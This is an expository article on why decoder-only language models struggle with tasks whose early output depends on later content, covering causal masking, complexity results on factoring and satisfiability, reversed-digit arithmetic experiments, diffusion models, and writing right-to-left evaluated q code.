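# The limits of left-to-right generation in decoder-only language models, and ways around them

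## How a decoder-only model writes, and what its fixed order rules out

Most large language models generate text from left to right, one token (a word, part of a word, a digit or a punctuation mark) at a time. The model computes each token from the ones before it, so no token can depend on a later one. This does little harm in ordinary prose, but the beginning of some outputs depends on the end. The leading digit of a sum depends on carries that start at the last digit, the words in a line of verse have to lead to its rhyme, and a route through a maze can be easier to trace back from the exit. Researchers have tried remedies ranging from having the model write its output backwards to training models that fill in text in any order.

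Suppose a model is writing the sentence "The cat sat down" and each word is one token. Given the prefix "The", the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary (50,257 tokens in OpenAI's GPT-2). A sampling step picks one, say "cat", and adds it to the prefix. The model then reads "The cat" and computes new probabilities, and the cycle repeats until it produces a special token that marks the end of the text. This is called autoregressive generation.

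"Left to right" loosely means "first to last". Computers store Hebrew and Arabic text in reading order and arrange it from right to left only when displaying it. A model therefore generates Arabic from the first word to the last, just as it does English.

Most language models are decoder-only transformers. A transformer keeps a vector of numbers for each position in the text and updates these vectors through a stack of layers. In the attention part of a layer, each position computes scores for the positions in the text, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of the vectors. The causal mask is a rule that sets the score to minus infinity wherever the other position comes later. If s(i, j) is the score that position i computes for position j, the weight is

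w(i, j) = exp(s(i, j)) / [exp(s(i, 1)) + ... + exp(s(i, i))] for j ≤ i, and 0 for j > i.

"Causal" here refers to order in the sequence, not to cause and effect. In the example, the position that holds "cat" can use information only from "The" and itself. Changing "sat" to "ran" doesn't affect what the model computes at that position, however many layers it has.

The mask also makes training efficient. The model receives the whole sentence at once, and every position predicts the next token: "cat" from "The", "sat" from "The cat", "down" from "The cat sat". Because no position has access to later tokens, a text of n tokens yields n − 1 training predictions in parallel, as Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler (2024) point out in *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models*. The loss for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. If the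 model puts most of its probability on "dog" after "The", the loss is large, but the next prediction still starts from "The cat". This is teacher forcing: in training, the model always continues from the correct text and never from its own mistakes. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) argue in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* that critics of next-token prediction often conflate teacher forcing with autoregressive generation, although the two fail in different ways.

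### Why any order will do in principle

The probability of a whole text breaks up into next-token probabilities by the chain rule:

p(x1, ..., xn) = p(x1) × p(x2 | x1) × ... × p(xn | x1, ..., xn−1)

or, more briefly, the product over i of p(xi | x1, ..., xi−1). For the example sentence this is p(The) × p(cat | The) × p(sat | The cat) × p(down | The cat sat). The rule is an identity and holds for every probability distribution, so a next-token predictor that got each factor exactly right would reproduce any distribution over texts, whether of novels or of proofs. Nothing in it favours the first token. One may equally start with p(down) and go on to p(sat | down), or take the words in some scrambled order, as long as each factor conditions on everything chosen so far.

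Papadopoulos and colleagues illustrate this with the multiplication table, written as 81 expressions such as 3 × 4 = 12. The surprise at each digit is −ln p, where p is the digit's probability given the digits already read. Going forwards, the 3 and the 4 each add ln 9, about 2.2, and the digits of the product add nothing because they follow with certainty. Going backwards, the final 2 adds 1.91, since 12 of the 81 products end in 2. The 1 before it adds 1.10, since 4 of those 12 products equal 12. The 4 then adds 1.39, since four ordered pairs multiply to 12, and the 3 adds nothing because it is now certain. The total is ln 81, about 4.4, in both directions, but it is distributed differently over the digits.

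The same holds for averages over a whole body of text. *Any-Order GPT as Masked Diffusion Model* (Xue, Xie and colleagues, 2025) notes that the lowest loss a perfect model can reach is the entropy of the data, which is the same for every order of generation. In practice, a network trained on one fixed random order learned much more slowly than the same network trained from left to right, which the paper attributes to the practical difficulty of learning. The chain rule determines what a predictor with unlimited resources could represent, but not how much work any single factor takes.

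### Tokens that stay written

A decoder-only model that has written "The cat sat" cannot delete "cat". *Diffusion Language Models* (Bertolani, Bucciarelli and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the drawbacks of left-to-right generation, because the model makes one decision after another and can hardly revisit them. The model can still reread its text and add a correction, such as "no, the dog sat down", or write the whole sentence again. The program around the model may then show the user only the last version.

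Because wrong tokens stay in the text, errors can accumulate. Suppose a question has one correct answer of L tokens and the model gets each token wrong with probability ε. The chance of a flawless answer is (1 − ε)^L, which is about 0.13 when ε = 0.01 and L = 200. Making the error rate ten times lower allows a text only about ten times longer at the same odds. The calculation assumes that a single wrong token spoils the result, which is true of long division but not of most emails. Bachmann and Nagarajan add that a model with a 1% error rate at each step has still learned a good plan. A program that checks the output, backs up and tries again may be able to recover that plan.

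Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, offer a theoretical reply to the claim that drift is inevitable. They study recurrent neural networks, an older type of model that reads text token by token and carries its memory along. They show that if such a network is large enough and is trained only on next-token loss, no test of limited size that examines k tokens in a row gains more than a small advantage in telling the network's continuations from genuine ones. The network size required grows with k but does not depend on the length of the document. However, the result covers only recurrent networks, and the running time that the theorem allows grows faster than exponentially in k. Each test also starts from a genuine prefix, so the result bears more on the next k tokens than on a model that has been continuing its own output for pages.

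### When one order is harder than the other

Suppose a model is asked for two random two-digit primes and their product. If it writes 89 and 97 first, it only has to multiply them to get 8633. If it writes 8633 first, it has to factor that number to know that the next one is 89 with probability 1/2 and cannot be 83. The product-first order is harder to compute even though, by the chain rule, the full answer has the same probability in both orders. There are 21 two-digit primes, so the primes-first order has probability 1/21 × 1/21 × 1 = 1/441. In the product-first order, 8633 has probability 2/441, because both 89 × 97 and 97 × 89 produce it. Then 89 follows with probability 1/2 and 97 with probability 1, which again gives 1/441.

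With four digits this means trying two dozen primes at most. With several hundred digits it is a problem that cryptographers commonly assume no efficient algorithm can solve. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *theoretical limitations of autoregressive models*, turns the assumption into a proof by contradiction. Suppose a fast next-token model could write the product and then its two factors with the right probabilities. Anyone with a large number to factor could insert it as though the model had already written it, let the model continue, and read off the factors. An ordinary program avoids the difficulty because it can pick 89 and 97, keep them in memory and print the product first. The model has nowhere to keep such a choice except in the tokens it writes. (A transformer does reuse its internal calculations from earlier positions, but these follow from the tokens on the page and so contain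 no secret choice of primes.)

A model that rarely succeeds at factoring can't match the correct distribution by favouring products that happen to be easy to factor. The essay's appendix shows that if the model factors a random product with average probability below ε, its output overlaps with the correct distribution by less than the square root of ε. A success rate of one in ten thousand therefore caps the overlap at 1%. Cao and Vempala similarly conclude that, beyond some length of number, every ordinary next-token model is almost entirely wrong about the distribution, even though a short program samples from it exactly. The essay offers detective stories and Sudoku puzzles only as everyday analogies, because their makers choose the culprit or the solution before they write the clues.

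Even in the easier digit order, multiplication is somewhat harder than "only multiplication" suggests. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) studies an idealised transformer whose attention picks out single positions instead of blending many. It proves that, to give one digit of the product of two N-digit numbers, such a model needs written working whose length grows at least in proportion to N. It also conjectures that the answer digits already written cannot replace that working. *The Scratchpad Complexity of Autoregressive Multiplication with Hard Attention* (2026) proves that, for a wide family of fixed output orders, the middle digits stay almost unpredictable even when the earlier digits are all correct. So this kind of model cannot solve long multiplication just by reordering the digits, but it can if it works out the full product before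 writing any of the answer, and the digits can then come in any order.

Factoring is one case of a more general limit on next-token models, which Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021) established in *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives*. Their example is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether any assignment of values makes a logical formula over true-or-false variables true. Consider texts that consist of a formula followed by an assignment that satisfies it, such as "(A1 or not A2 or A3) and (A1 or not A4)" followed by 1101. Checking such a text is quick, but predicting the first digit after the formula can be hard. If a formula F does not use the variable A1, then the new formula "not A1, or F" always has a solution, because A1 = 0 satisfies it. It has a solution that begins with 1 exactly when F itself has a solution. A model that could always determine whether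 the digit 1 has a probability above zero would therefore solve satisfiability, which is NP-complete and therefore at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly.

More training does not help, because the proof already assumes the best possible parameters. Trained weights act as precomputed hints, and Lin and colleagues assume, as most complexity theorists do, that hints of moderate size cannot make NP-complete problems easy (formally, that NP is not contained in P/poly). It follows that the number of parameters must grow faster than any polynomial in the length of the text. Approximation does not avoid the problem, since getting the probabilities right to within a constant factor is just as hard. These results describe growth, so they do not give the length at which a particular model fails, and a formula with ten variables need not be a problem.

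Even when each next-token probability is easy to compute, left-to-right generation offers no efficient, exact way to fix the last word of a text and work out what should lead up to it. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) gives the example of finding the probability that a text ends in the word "love". An exact answer requires adding up the probabilities of all the texts that end that way, and for a ten-token text in GPT-2's vocabulary there are 50,257^9, or about 2 × 10^42, ways to fill the first nine places. Finding the most probable complete text involves the same difficulty, according to *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026). Sampling gives estimates, but they are poor when the desired ending is rare.

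### A task that the mask makes impossible

In the cases so far the obstacle is the amount of computation, but the causal mask can also block a task whose computation is trivial. Alur, Hays and colleagues (2025) studied such a task in *The Impossibility of Inverse Permutation Learning in Transformer Models*. The input is a description of how a list was shuffled, followed by the shuffled list, and the model must restore the original order. If "The cat" is shuffled to "cat The", positions 1 and 2 describe the shuffle, position 3 holds "cat" and position 4 holds "The". To hold the restored list, the model needs "The" and "cat" in neighbouring positions, in that order. Only position 4 has access to "The", and there is no position after it to hold "cat". Every shuffle that changes the order moves at least one item back, so restoring the list always requires moving an item forward, which the mask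 prevents however many layers the model has.

The theorem applies only to transformers that have attention layers without the feed-forward blocks real models put between them, use a very simple encoding of position, and must write the answer within the positions the input already occupies. Alur and colleagues give two constructions that avoid this limitation, each with just two layers. One removes the mask. The other keeps the mask and appends as many blank scratch tokens to the input as the list has items. The content of these tokens doesn't matter because they only provide room after the end of the list.

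The team also trained a two-layer model on lists of ten items. With the mask, its mean squared error stayed at about 2.5, the level of random guessing, but without the mask it fell to 0.00015. They give a proof for the scratch-token version but report no training run, so it is unclear how readily a model would learn it.

A model that writes out the restored list as its answer gets this room automatically, because every generated token adds a position after the input. The theorem therefore rules out sorting the input in place before the model starts to write, but not sorting it in the reply. Alur and colleagues conjecture that the extra positions may be part of why it helps a model to write out its reasoning, even if the additional tokens carry no meaning.

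Even when the architecture permits a solution, training may not find it. Bachmann and Nagarajan found that teacher forcing can fail to teach a model to look ahead, which means working out a later token in order to choose the present one, on a problem that the same network solves easily when it generates the answer in another order. Models trained on "A is B" also often cannot answer a question that requires "B is A", a failure known as the reversal curse.

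### Ways around the fixed order

The most direct remedy is to have the model write its output in reverse order. To obtain the list 8633, 89, 97, the model writes 97, 89, 8633, and a one-line program reverses it. Someone has to know beforehand which end is easier to start from, and in work on arithmetic, researchers have usually chosen by hand. *Chain of Thought in Order* (2025) describes an attempt to automate the choice by searching for the output order that a network learns most easily for each task.

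A model can also write left to right in an intermediate notation that is easier to produce in that order. An ordinary program or a second call to the model then converts the result into the form wanted, though anything the notation cannot express is lost. This works best when the conversion is mechanical, as it often is between two ways of writing the same program.

The scratchpad, also called chain of thought, is working that the model writes before its final answer. The model can write 89 and 97 in its working, multiply them, and then state the result in whatever order the user asked for, so it never has to factor the product. According to *Beyond Autoregression* (2024), theoretical work supports the idea that intermediate steps extend what an autoregressive transformer can express. Lin and colleagues explain why the working must come first. Hidden symbols enlarge the range of distributions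 that a next-token model can represent only when they come before the visible text. The working also makes the output longer, and each added token is another chance of an error.

Masked diffusion models don't generate tokens in a fixed order. In training, a program picks a probability between 0 and 1 and blanks out each token of a text with that probability. The model then predicts the missing tokens from those that remain, usually without a causal mask, so it can use the words on both sides of a gap. To generate text, the model starts from a row of blanks. At each step it outputs token probabilities for every blank, and a sampling procedure fills some of them, often those where the model is most confident. The model then runs again on the partly filled row. The example sentence might go from □ □ □ □ to □ cat □ □, then to □ cat □ down, and finally to "The cat sat down".

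Xue and colleagues show that the training objective of such a model is mathematically the same as learning to predict the tokens in all possible orders, averaged with equal weight. Four tokens, for example, have 24 possible orders. Their any-order model learned more slowly at first than a left-to-right model of the same design. When they presented a tenth of the training examples in left-to-right order, it got better at predicting text in that order and, more surprisingly, in the other orders too.

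Bertolani and colleagues describe diffusion as a way to refine a whole text in parallel. In the basic scheme, the model can fill in blanks in any order, but it cannot change a token afterward unless the designer adds a step that blanks out doubtful tokens again. The free order helps only when the easy part happens to come first. A diffusion model that fills in 8633 before its factors still has to factor it.

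The number of steps can be close to the number of tokens, and the network processes the entire row at each step. Block diffusion is a compromise in which the model writes blocks of tokens from left to right and fills the blanks within each block in parallel. Bertolani and colleagues compare models of both kinds, among them LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter model trained from scratch on 2.3 trillion tokens. Dream, with 7 billion parameters, was instead made by retraining an existing left-to-right model to fill in blanks.

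## Adding numbers with the digits written in reverse

The sum of 445 and 554 is 999, and the sum of 445 and 555 is 1000. Raising the last digit of the second number by one changes every digit of the answer, including the leading digit, which a decoder-only model has to write first. The model therefore has to work out every carry internally before it produces its first token. The causal mask is not the obstacle, since both numbers come before the answer and the model can read all their digits.

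Let a(i) and b(i) be the digits in column i, counted from the right, and let c(i) be the carry that arrives in that column, with c(1) = 0. The answer digit and the next carry are

s(i) = (a(i) + b(i) + c(i)) mod 10

c(i+1) = 1 if a(i) + b(i) + c(i) ≥ 10, and 0 otherwise.

A column passes on a carry only if its two digits add up to 10 or more, or if they add up to 9 and the column receives a carry. In 445 + 555, the tens and hundreds columns both add up to 9, so the carry from the units travels all the way to the front. Ten of the 100 possible pairs of digits add up to 9. With random numbers, the column to the right is therefore enough to determine the carry nine times out of ten, and the two columns to the right are enough 99 times out of 100. Because long carry chains are rare, a model with a crude shortcut can still get most sums right.

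### One column at a time

The model can instead write the answer to 128 + 367 from its last digit to its first. The units give 8 + 7 = 15, so it writes 5 and the carry is 1. The tens give 2 + 6 + 1 = 9, so it writes 9 and the carry is 0. The hundreds give 1 + 3 + 0 = 4, so it writes 4. The text now reads 128+367=594, and a one-line program reverses 594 to get 495. Each step uses two digits and a carry, however long the numbers are.

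The carry never appears in the text, but the model can work it out from the column it has just finished, as *The Confidence Shortcut* (2026) explains for sums of 32-digit numbers. The digits being added determine the carry unless they add up to 9, in which case the model also needs the answer digit. A 0 means that a carry came into the column and passed to the next one, and a 9 means that there was no carry.

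*Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2023) states two lemmas about digit order. The first is that any procedure that writes the digits of a sum from the most significant to the least must have access to every digit of both numbers from the start. The second is that there is a procedure for the opposite order that needs only the two digits of the current column and the carry from the previous one. The first lemma describes the worst case. In 128 + 367, for example, the tens add up to 8, which rules out a carry into the hundreds whatever the ones digits are. Neither lemma guarantees that training will lead a model to the simple procedure.

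### The 2023 experiment

Lee and colleagues trained NanoGPT, a small decoder-only transformer with 10.6 million parameters, from random weights and only on sums of numbers with up to three digits. Each character was one token. Random sampling yields very few short numbers and an uneven mix of carries, so they balanced the training set for number length and carries. With 10,000 training examples, the model that wrote its answers in normal order got 87.18% of the test sums right, while the model that wrote them in reverse got 99.97%.

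With digits in normal order, accuracy levelled off a little above 85%, while in reverse order it rose sharply between 1,000 and 4,000 examples, with the jump at about 2,500. Lee and colleagues offer an explanation from linear algebra. An addition table, where the entry in row i and column j is i + j, is the sum of two simple tables, one that depends only on the row and one that depends only on the column. An algorithm can fill in such a table from a small share of its entries, but it fails abruptly if the share is too small. For two-digit numbers, the algorithm and the transformer both improved sharply at around 1,500 examples. The parallel is limited, because the algorithm cannot fill a row that has no entries, whereas NanoGPT correctly added numbers that had never occurred in its training data.

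Lee and colleagues also compared two scratchpad formats. In both, the model writes out its working from the last column to the first, then gives the answer in normal order. The simplified scratchpad lists one answer digit and one carry per column. The detailed one also spells out the remaining digits and the calculation at each step.

| Format | Tokens per example | Examples needed for about 100% |
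|---|---|---|
| Normal order | 13 | not reached |
| Reversed answer | 15 | more than 4,000 |
| Simplified scratchpad | 64 | 2,000 |
| Detailed scratchpad | 281 | 1,000 |

The detailed scratchpad needs the fewest training examples, but the reversed format needs the fewest tokens. 1,000 detailed examples contain 281,000 tokens, compared with 128,000 for 2,000 simplified scratchpad examples and 60,000 for 4,000 reversed ones. Scratchpads also make every answer longer once the model is trained. A model can learn to add without using the working it writes, since one trained on simplified scratchpads with random digits in place of the correct ones still reached full accuracy, although it needed more examples.

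In another test, which bears more directly on the lemmas, the team replaced the first two digits of an answer with random wrong ones and let the model write the third. In reverse order the third digit was right 81% of the time and never off by more than one, as expected if the model adds the column correctly but sometimes gets the carry wrong. In normal order the third digit is the units digit, which needs no carry, yet the model got it right only half the time and was off by more than one in 38% of cases. It had evidently come to depend on the preceding digits in a way the task does not require.

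Reversal also helped with subtraction but did little for multiplying two-digit numbers. That fits the proof, mentioned above, that no simple reordering removes the difficulty of computing the middle digits of a long product. Reversing the target also helps models trace paths, where the goal corresponds to the last digit of a sum.

### RevOrder and the digits that are missing from the page

*RevOrder* (Shen, Shen and Zhu, 2024) turned the idea into a notation for larger language models. The model writes 128+367=r|594=495, where r| means that the digits after it are in reverse order. For plain addition and subtraction, an ordinary program can put the digits back in normal order, so the marker is the only extra token.

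Shen and colleagues measure an equation's difficulty by counting the digits the model needs for its next token but cannot find in the text so far. In 123 + 179 = 302, the leading 3 depends on a carry out of the tens, which depends on a carry out of the units, so the count is 2. In normal order, the worst-case count grows in proportion to the length of the numbers, but in reverse order it never exceeds 1. When the team trained several models to add 15-digit numbers in normal order, accuracy fell steadily as the longest chain of carries grew. Larger models handled somewhat longer chains, but extra size helped little on the longest ones.

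With the reversed notation, a model of 1.1 billion parameters got every test sum and difference right for numbers of up to 16 digits. GPT-4 without tools got 94.1% of sums right when both numbers had 16 digits, but only 9.4% when one had 16 and the other eight. The training data already contained numbers of up to 16 digits, so the perfect score doesn't measure how well the model handles longer ones. Division was the exception, at 99.4% for 12-digit numbers divided by 6-digit ones. The model has to estimate each digit of the quotient before it can check it, and all the errors came from bad estimates.

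Shen and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, with the calculations rewritten in reverse. Its score rose from 41.6 to 44.4, and the share of correct calculations rose from 88.9% to 94.1%. The model had to flip the digits back itself. For 256 − 392, it wrote 661- and correctly flipped this to −166, but the right answer is −136. The team attributes most of the remaining errors to too little training in the new format, and would rather introduce it during pretraining than afterwards.

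### Models that have already learned to add normally

A large pretrained model has seen almost all its sums in normal order, so a reversed format may clash with what it has learned. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned Davinci, the largest of the GPT-3 models, on 1,000 examples in each format. Reversal raised its accuracy on addition from 34% to 80.9% but lowered its accuracy on subtraction from 84.8% to 66.0%. They suspect that the model first had to unlearn its normal-order arithmetic. With the detailed scratchpad format, it reached 99.5% on both operations.

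Ni (2026), in *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, goes further and concludes that reversed digits, like changes to the tokenizer or the architecture, are often of no use once a large model has been pretrained. That looks too strong for reversed digits, since Davinci's accuracy on addition more than doubled and Llama 2 improved on every operation that Shen and colleagues reversed. The marker may have helped by keeping the new format distinct from the number format the model has already learned, but none of these experiments compared a reversed format with and without it.

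A model can also add from the left without reversing the digits. *Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models* (2026) describes a method taught to schoolchildren, which starts with the leftmost digits and corrects the running total whenever a later column produces a carry. For 445 + 555, the running total goes from 9 to 99. The units then add up to 10, so the 99 becomes 100 and a 0 follows it, giving 1000. A model can write each corrected total after the old one, though this makes the text longer, as usual.

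### Longer numbers than in training

Reversal does not by itself teach a model to add numbers of any length. NanoGPT did badly on sums longer than those in its training data, and also on a length in the middle that Lee and colleagues left out. They conclude that the model had learned a mapping for the lengths it saw and not a general method. Reversal did limit how many examples the model needed to learn each additional digit. A model that could add k-digit numbers needed between 1,000 and 5,000 more examples to learn k + 1 digits in reverse order or with a scratchpad, while in normal order the number kept growing with k.

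The second lemma assumes that the model can find the right column. In a transformer, this depends on the position encoding, which marks where each token is. NanoGPT learned a separate encoding for each position. If the numbers are a few digits longer than in training, the units digit of the first number lands in a position where no units digit appeared in training. Most current models use rotary encodings, which express how far apart two tokens are, but Ni notes that these also work poorly at distances that did not occur in training.

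Later work therefore changed what the position signal describes. Abacus Embeddings, which Ni discusses, encode each digit's place within its number and supply this information again at every layer. Position coupling gives the same position number to all digits of the same place value, in both addends and in the answer, so the model can match up the columns at any length. Both schemes require knowing in advance that the text is a sum and which digits belong together, and Ni points out that Abacus Embeddings need to be part of the architecture from the start.

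### The largest digit comes first in training

A model trained on reversed answers can still learn the leading digits first, rather than starting with the units as a child does. *Shattered Compositionality* (Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues, 2026) measured the error in each digit throughout training, using a transformer the size of NanoGPT and a million sums of four numbers between 0 and 999. The model learned the thousands digit first, then the hundreds, the tens and finally the units, whether it wrote the answer forwards, in reverse or in two scrambled orders. Sums of two numbers showed the same pattern. In the main experiment, the normal order even converged faster than the reversed one.

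Zhao and colleagues explain this by how much a single input digit helps predict the answer. If one of the four numbers begins with 9, the total is likely to be large, so the leading digit of an input helps predict the leading digit of the sum. Knowing that one number ends in 7 doesn't help predict the sum's last digit, because all ten digits remain equally likely until the last digits of the other three numbers are also known. The model learns the easy correlation first, and the lower digits become learnable only afterwards.

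An experiment supports this account. In the reversed format the thousands digit comes last, so the model never needs it to write the others. Yet when the team switched off the training signal for only that digit, the error rate on the other three stayed near 90%, the level of random guessing, throughout training. Larger networks and a pretrained model with a billion parameters also learned the digits from the highest place value to the lowest.

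This does not overturn the 2023 result. Lee and colleagues trained on 10,000 balanced sums of two numbers and measured how accurate the model became, whereas Zhao and colleagues trained on a million sums of four numbers and examined what the model learned first. The lemmas concern the information each step requires once a method is in place, and they hold for any training run. The newer study does undermine the explanation that reversal works because the model learns the schoolbook procedure column by column. It also suggests that reversal's advantage may depend on the task and the amount of data, since it disappeared with four numbers and a million examples.

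### How pretrained models add in normal order

Ordinary language models still write sums from left to right, and they are correct more often than the first lemma might suggest. *The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) studies Mistral-7B, Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B and proposes that they look ahead by one digit. To choose the first digit of 147 + 293, such a model also uses the tens digits, which add up to 13, so there is a carry and the answer begins with 4. In 147 + 255 the tens digits add up to 9, which isn't enough to determine whether the answer begins with 3 or 4. The units digits add up to 12, and the resulting carry makes the sum 402.

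Baeumel and colleagues calculate that this shortcut gets the first digit right 97.4% of the time. A column can add up to any of 19 values, from 0 to 18, and the shortcut has to guess between two digits only when the value is 9, so its expected accuracy is (18 + 0.5)/19. Gemma scored 97.1% and Mistral 94.6%, and both did slightly better when the prompt included a worked sum. However, the calculation treats all 19 values as equally likely, and 9 is the most common. Ten of the hundred possible digit pairs add up to 9, so the shortcut should succeed about 95% of the time. Gemma's score is a little above that, so it may use some information from digits further to the right.

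Stronger evidence for the shortcut comes from where the errors fall. On sums built to test this, Gemma and Mistral did well when the tens column determined the carry and poorly when it added up to 9, whether or not there was a carry. The team also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that try to read a quantity from a network's internal activations. While the models were choosing the hundreds digit, the probes could identify the answer's tens digit fairly well but got the units digit right less than 24% of the time. Llama-3 writes three digits as one token, yet it behaved the same way at the boundary between tokens. Its accuracy on the thousands digit dropped sharply on sums like 111,382 + 111,634, where the carry starts in the tens and passes through a hundreds column that adds up to 9.

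Adding more than two numbers makes one digit of lookahead less useful, because the carry can be 2 or more. In 186 + 261 + 198 + 256, the tens add up to 28, so the carry into the hundreds is 2 or 3, depending on the units. For four numbers, the predicted accuracy on the first digit falls to 88%. Measured accuracy followed the prediction closely as more numbers were added, but fell below it with eight or more.

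A network may also encode the carry without using it in the expected way. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, trained probes on Olmo-3-7B, a model whose developers have published every stage of its training, and could easily read off the carries. He then took the activations from just before a column in one sum and put them into another sum with the opposite carry. In 64 attempts, the model never gave the answer that the swapped carry implied. Either the model also keeps the carry somewhere else or the intervention missed the right spot, and the results do not show which. The finished model got all two-digit sums right, but only 82% of those with four digits and 70% of those with six. Among sums of the same length, longer chains of carries were not always harder, which one would not expect if lookahead were the only difficulty.

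A left-to-right transformer can add accurately without reversing the digits. In *Don't Train It, Write It* (2026), an AI agent wrote a procedure for addition directly into the weights of two small open models, the 0.5- and 1.5-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. The modified models answered in normal order without writing out intermediate steps. In all ten sessions they got every test sum right, from 1 to 30 digits, although the agent had only been able to run the model on numbers of up to 12 digits. A model conventionally fine-tuned on the same practice material became less accurate as the numbers grew. The architecture can therefore implement a far better method of addition than training usually produces.

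### Long sums in large commercial models

Scale reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and other models, all since superseded, 100 sums at each length from 1 to 100 digits and asked for just the answer. Without a tool, all the models became much less accurate as the numbers got longer, and most got a noticeable share of sums wrong by 20 digits.

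Two types of mistake account for 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 62.9% of GPT-5's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. One is the borderline carry, where a column adds up to 9 and the model carries anyway, or adds up to 10 and it fails to carry. These errors are roughly independent, so the previous section's formula for accumulating errors applies, but only to the borderline columns. A 75-digit sum typically contains 15 of them, so a model with a 1% error rate on each would get 86% of such sums right.

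The other type of mistake is an alignment error, in which the model shifts one number by a few places against the other, as if it had lined up the columns wrongly on paper. Claude Opus 4.1 mostly made carrying errors, but GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly made alignment errors. The tokenizer seems to be involved. GPT-5 reads digits in groups of three from the left, with any one or two left over at the end, and it was more accurate when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three. Alignment errors are unrelated to the direction of writing, so reversing the answer would not obviously help with them. This is one reason to doubt that the fixed order explains all the trouble with long sums.

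Written reasoning helps the large models. In *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025), GPT-5 got 76.6% of additions right with minimal reasoning and 98.4% with the maximum, counting only the first 15 significant digits. Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 82.2% to 91.0%. Ni found a similar effect in Gemini 3 across 44 numerical tasks, including addition. Extended reasoning raised its accuracy from 63.4% to 85.0% on inputs longer than the standard range, using 21 times as many tokens, but accuracy dropped from 92.5% to 86.4% on standard-length inputs.

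Smaller models can make mistakes in the working itself. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026), Qwen3-32B added 35-digit numbers correctly 26% of the time when it answered directly, 14% when it reasoned step by step in its own way, and 39% when the prompt spelled out the column-by-column rule. At almost every length, the other models tested did worse with the rule than with the better of the other two prompts.

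Using a calculator is more reliable than any of these methods. Of the systems Bie and colleagues tested, only Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution stayed accurate at every length. It usually wrote a short Python script, and its few errors came when it did not run one or miscopied the result.

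## Writing code in q, a language evaluated from right to left

Some programming languages pose a problem like carrying in addition, because the computer evaluates each line of code from right to left. One of them is q, the language of the kdb+ database, which banks and trading firms use to analyse market data. In 2025 the programmer Gabi Teodoru blamed this order for models' bad q code in a post called *Why LLMs Can't Write Q/Kdb+*. Other programmers blamed the shortage of public q code or q's terse syntax. Models have since become much better at q, although they still write from left to right.

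### A language without operator precedence

The family of languages that includes q begins with APL, which Kenneth Iverson developed as a notation for algorithms without explicit loops or indexing, according to *Neural Code Translation of Legacy Code* (2026). APL's functions act on whole arrays and take either one argument, on the right, or two, one on each side. In `2 3 ⍴ ⍳ 6`, ⍳ produces the numbers 1 to 6 and ⍴ then arranges them in two rows of three, so the last step is written first. In NumPy, Python's array library, a programmer can write the steps in the order they happen, as in `np.arange(1, 7).reshape(2, 3)`.

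J and k are direct descendants of APL, as *Array Languages Make Neural Networks Fast* (2019) notes. According to *Technical Report: Full-Stack Fine-Tuning for the Q Programming Language* (2025), by researchers at Morgan Stanley and Prime Intellect, Arthur Whitney created kdb+ at Kx Systems in the late 1990s, and q is a more readable layer on top of k.

In all these languages, an operator takes the single item on its left and the result of everything on its right. KX, the company that sells kdb+, writes of operator precedence in its q textbook, "There is none." In q, 3*4+5 is therefore 27, because 4+5 comes first. To get 17, the result under the usual order of operations, a programmer writes (3*4)+5 or 5+3*4.

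### The Newton's-method example

Teodoru's example is a formula for square roots. Newton's method starts with a guess y for the square root of x and replaces it with the average of y and x/y:

new y = ½ (y + x/y)

With x = 9 and y = 2, the new guess is ½ (2 + 4.5) = 3.25. The next is 3.01, already close to 3.

Teodoru reports that Claude wrote Newton's update for the square root of x as 0.5*y+x%2*y, where y is the current guess and % is division. With x = 9 and y = 2, q starts from the right and computes 2*y = 4, then 9%4 = 2.25, then 2 + 2.25 = 4.25, and finally half of that, 2.125. The code runs without an error, but if a program repeats the step, the guesses settle at about 2.121, the square root of 4.5 instead of 9. The correct expression, 0.5*y+x%y, is shorter and gives 9%2 = 4.5, then 6.5, then 3.25.

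Claude's version looks like the formula multiplied out, 0.5y + x/(2y), which is correct algebra. But the code doesn't work under the ordinary rules either, since they give 1 + 9 = 10. The right half, `x%2*y`, is correct only if `2*y` is evaluated first, as it is in q, but the left half, `0.5*y+`, needs the ordinary rule that multiplication comes before addition. Adding one pair of parentheses, `(0.5*y)+x%2*y`, gives the correct result in q, 3.25.

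According to Teodoru, Claude knows that q evaluates from right to left with no operator precedence but struggles to write code that follows this rule. A human programmer can type `x%y`, move the cursor to the left and put `0.5*y+` in front. A decoder-only model can only append, so it writes `0.5` first, even though q multiplies by 0.5 last. One commenter remarked that a person would also struggle with an editor that could only append.

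### Drafting backwards or in another notation

In reversed drafting, the model would write the expression in the order of evaluation, `y % x + y * 0.5`. If x is 9 and y is 2, a reader going from left to right starts with 2, divides 9 by it to get 4.5, adds 2 and multiplies by 0.5 to get 3.25. A program then reverses the order of the tokens to produce `0.5*y+x%y`. It has to keep each token intact, because reversing the characters would turn 0.5 into 5.0, and it has to swap opening and closing parentheses.

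In the draft, however, y % x means x divided by y, the opposite of its meaning in nearly all the code a model has learned from. The model would exchange one unfamiliar convention for another. Reversed digits caused a similar problem for large pretrained models. Commenters proposed several forms of this remedy, including a draft in reverse Polish notation, where each operator follows its operands (x y % y + 0.5 *), but reported no tests.

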